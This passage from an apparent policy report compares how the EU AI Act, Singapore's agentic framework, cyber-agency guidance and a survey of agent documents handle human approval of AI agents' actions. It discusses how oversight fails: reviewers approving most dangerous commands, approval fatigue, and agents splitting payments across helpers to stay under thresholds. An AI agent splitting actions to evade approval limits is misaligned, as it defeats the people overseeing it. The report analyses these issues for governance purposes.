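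Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. People must be able to use the logs to identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must follow the provider's instructions for using the system, but it can decide how to organise its own resources and activities to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial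 law.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share the work, typical logs of tool calls, times and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do or check what, which these logs don't record. Recording what the approver saw, who decided and why would supply some of the missing information.

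### Grading the system instead of the action

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act does not treat agents as a separate category, so an agent is high-risk only if it meets the ordinary tests. Paying suppliers is not among the uses mentioned above, so the invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, even though it can send €50,000 to a stranger. An agent that ranks job applicants probably is high-risk. If so, the employer using it has the same general duty of oversight whether the agent is opening a CV or sending a rejection.

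If the provider's instructions allow it, the employer could let the agent read CVs freely but require human approval for every rejection. The word "commensurate" arguably supports that arrangement, but Article 14 doesn't require it. Article 14 also covers a narrower range of stakes than this report's examples. It aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company's loss of its own money is mostly outside its scope.

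The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk on 19 May 2026. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they will influence regulators but won't be strictly binding. The guidelines help a company work out whether the duties apply, but not which actions a person should approve.

Other parts of the Act may still affect the invoice agent. Since August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents meant to interact with people or generate content, which could include one that emails suppliers. The EU can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to class it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

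The Act does require human approval before a deployer acts on a biometric identification, such as a match from recognising someone's face at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match. The log must identify those people, the database searched and the input that produced the match. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

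Police who use such a system to search recorded material for a particular suspect must also get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, with an exception for some initial identifications. They can request it up to 48 hours after the search. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. Late approval makes some sense when deletion can undo part of the harm, but it would do little for a payment that has already left the bank.

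These provisions show that lawmakers can specify an action and who must approve it. They could be specific here because a biometric match is a well-defined event with an obvious potential victim. A category like "any consequential tool call" would be much harder to define.

### When the EU rules apply

The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

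| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Transparency for most agents that interact with people or generate content | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems with a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A company that follows a published standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, so the remaining standards may do more than Article 14 to settle what "commensurate" means in practice.

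### Singapore's framework and the scientists' consensus

Singapore published a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it the first in the world and describes it as a best-practice guide, so companies are not legally required to follow it. The current version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, dates from May and was updated in June.

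Under the framework, organisations should define checkpoints where a person must approve an action. The four triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. For the invoice agent, a change of bank details is a high-stakes decision, a payment to a new account may be irreversible, twenty payments to one supplier in an afternoon are unusual, and the €2,000 limit is a boundary the company set.

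Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that organisations should divide responsibility clearly among their teams and use contracts to settle security and data protection with outside firms. It also says they should run regular audits and allow for people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

In May 2026 Singapore also hosted a scientific meeting that produced a consensus report on AI safety research, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The one on human oversight recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The intervention can be approval beforehand, live monitoring, review in batches or oversight assisted by AI.

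The companion report recommends that developers build the screens and pause mechanisms that this requires, and that deployers choose the right kind of oversight for each action. If an agent hands work to other agents, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep oversight coherent across the chain. If that oversight included a shared total, it would help prevent splitting among helper agents. The consensus is a scientific document, not a policy, and creates no duties.

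It also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable for the invoice company's routine payments, but a company could easily use the recommendation to justify relaxing review of its largest payments long before it had enough evidence that the agent was reliable.

### Advice from cybersecurity agencies and NIST

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

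Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* summarises the agencies' advice on approval as "human approval should remain in place for high-impact actions". The agencies also recommend continuous monitoring, gradual deployment and strict limits on what agents can access. The guidance is advisory, and a company that follows it still has to decide which of its actions are high-impact.

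In its general AI framework, the US standards agency NIST treats risk management as a continuing process for the whole organisation. It has also consulted companies on agent security. Microsoft replied that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, while Anthropic and Perplexity warned about approval fatigue.

Draft guidance from Singapore's cybersecurity agency and a report from a Chinese standards committee both treat the possibility that human reviewers will be overwhelmed as a distinct risk. An alliance of Chinese developers has promised to notify users of critical operations as they happen, rather than only recording them in a log. Such a notice gives users a chance to react but doesn't pause the action.

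### Four gaps in the texts

| | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Singapore's framework | Consensus principle on human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions need approval? | Only some uses of biometric identification | Four broad categories | Depends on risk, reversibility and sensitivity |
| Is there a threshold? | Two reviewers for a biometric match, but no amounts | Users can set their own boundaries | No |
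| Does it cover cumulative effects? | Not specifically | The "unusual behaviour" trigger may catch some | Coherent oversight across a chain of agents, but no totals |
| Must reviewers prove effective? | Competence and training required, but no detection rate | Regular audits | No test set |

Banking rules are much more specific on the second and third points, with fixed amounts and running totals. The AI texts cover far more kinds of action, many of which have no obvious unit to count, so some vagueness is unavoidable. But leaving out cumulative effects is harder to justify where there is something to count, such as payments, deleted files or recipients. A company could fully follow the advice on high-impact actions and still let a large payment go out in small parts.

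The lack of a required detection rate matters even more because reviewers can perform so badly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist might ask whether the reviewer is trained, has enough information and can stop the system. Anthropic's professional testers might well have passed such a checklist, yet they approved most of the dangerous commands.

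### How often do public projects distinguish between actions?

If official texts leave the grading to developers and deployers, it matters whether they do it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents: 46 research papers and 17 others, which included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. To be included, a document had to describe a system that could do more than produce a single text reply, in enough detail to assess at least two of the system's controls.

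Each control was rated as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. To count as clearly sensitive to risk, a document had to distinguish between types of action, levels of uncertainty, stakes or affected areas. Requiring approval for everything didn't count. A checkpoint was clearly present only if there was a pause or review before a consequential action. A general promise to keep a human in the loop counted only as partial unless it specified when the person would step in and for which actions.

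| | Clearly present | Partial | Unclear | Absent | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to risk | 30 | 28 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Checkpoint before the action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 | 1 |

Nearly half of the documents (30) distinguished clearly between levels or kinds of risk, but fewer than one in ten (six) showed clearly where a check would take place. At least 24 documents therefore distinguished between risks without showing clearly where a check would take place. The figure of 30 may overstate how many documents grade actions, because a document could qualify by distinguishing levels of uncertainty.

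These figures don't show how common the controls are in working products. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, not a representative sample, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Many research papers had no reason to describe an approval process. One person did the main rating, with no independent second rater, so ratings in a category as broad as "partial" could be less reliable. Still, clear checkpoints were uncommon in both groups, appearing in 5 of the 46 papers and 1 of the 17 other documents.

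### Should firms or regulators set the thresholds?

The best reason to leave thresholds to firms is that a payment that is routine for one company could ruin another. Each firm also knows more than a regulator does about its error rates, reviewers and ability to undo mistakes.

Fixed rules also become outdated. Inflation has reduced the real value of the US threshold for reporting cash transactions, and the EU had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI before they took effect. Agents' tools change much faster than prices or laws. A published limit also lets people split an action into parts just small enough to avoid it.

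Some firms have graded actions by risk without being told to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. A law that prescribed one form of approval could have discouraged firms from varying their oversight in this way.

The main argument for fixed rules is that an agent's mistakes can harm outsiders. Suppose an insurer's agent cancels policies, and one cancellation in 1,000 is a mistake that costs the insurer €500 and the customer €20,000. If a €2 review catches 80% of mistakes, each review saves the insurer an average of 40 cents, so the insurer has no financial reason to pay for it. If the customer's loss is included, each review prevents an average of €16.40 of harm.

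Making the insurer pay for the customer's loss would correct its incentives without any threshold. But this works only if customers notice the mistake, can prove what caused it and have the means to complain. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the person who needs a remedy is often not the person who authorised the agent, and may never learn that an agent was involved. When that is likely, the case for requiring approval beforehand is much stronger.

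Firms can also set thresholds to suit their budgets, as TD Bank did when it left most of its transactions unmonitored. Until something goes wrong, a regulator has little evidence that a firm has failed to meet a standard such as "commensurate" oversight, but anyone can check whether two people confirmed a biometric match.

A single firm cannot enforce some limits by itself. Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents by who governs them: one organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or nobody in particular. They make no policy recommendations, but they explain why fewer controls are available at each step. If agents from ten companies each place a modest order with the same small supplier, every company can stay within its own limits while the supplier receives more orders than it can handle. Only the marketplace or a shared rule could cap the total.

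Regulators could let firms set the euro amounts and still fix parts of the method. They could require firms to count related actions together, to hold an action when the information needed to grade its stakes is missing, and to test reviewers with planted requests. Testing would burden small firms, since even 60 planted requests give only a rough estimate of reviewers' detection rate. A regulator might therefore limit that duty to firms whose agents can seriously harm outsiders.

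Firms could also publish which classes of action their agents can take and which need approval first. Shi and DiFranzo suggest separate classes for read-only work, reversible local edits, messages to outsiders, financial transactions, actions taken in someone's name and changes that are hard to reverse. Fraudsters would learn something from this about where the checks are, so a firm should be able to keep its exact limits confidential and show them only to its regulator.
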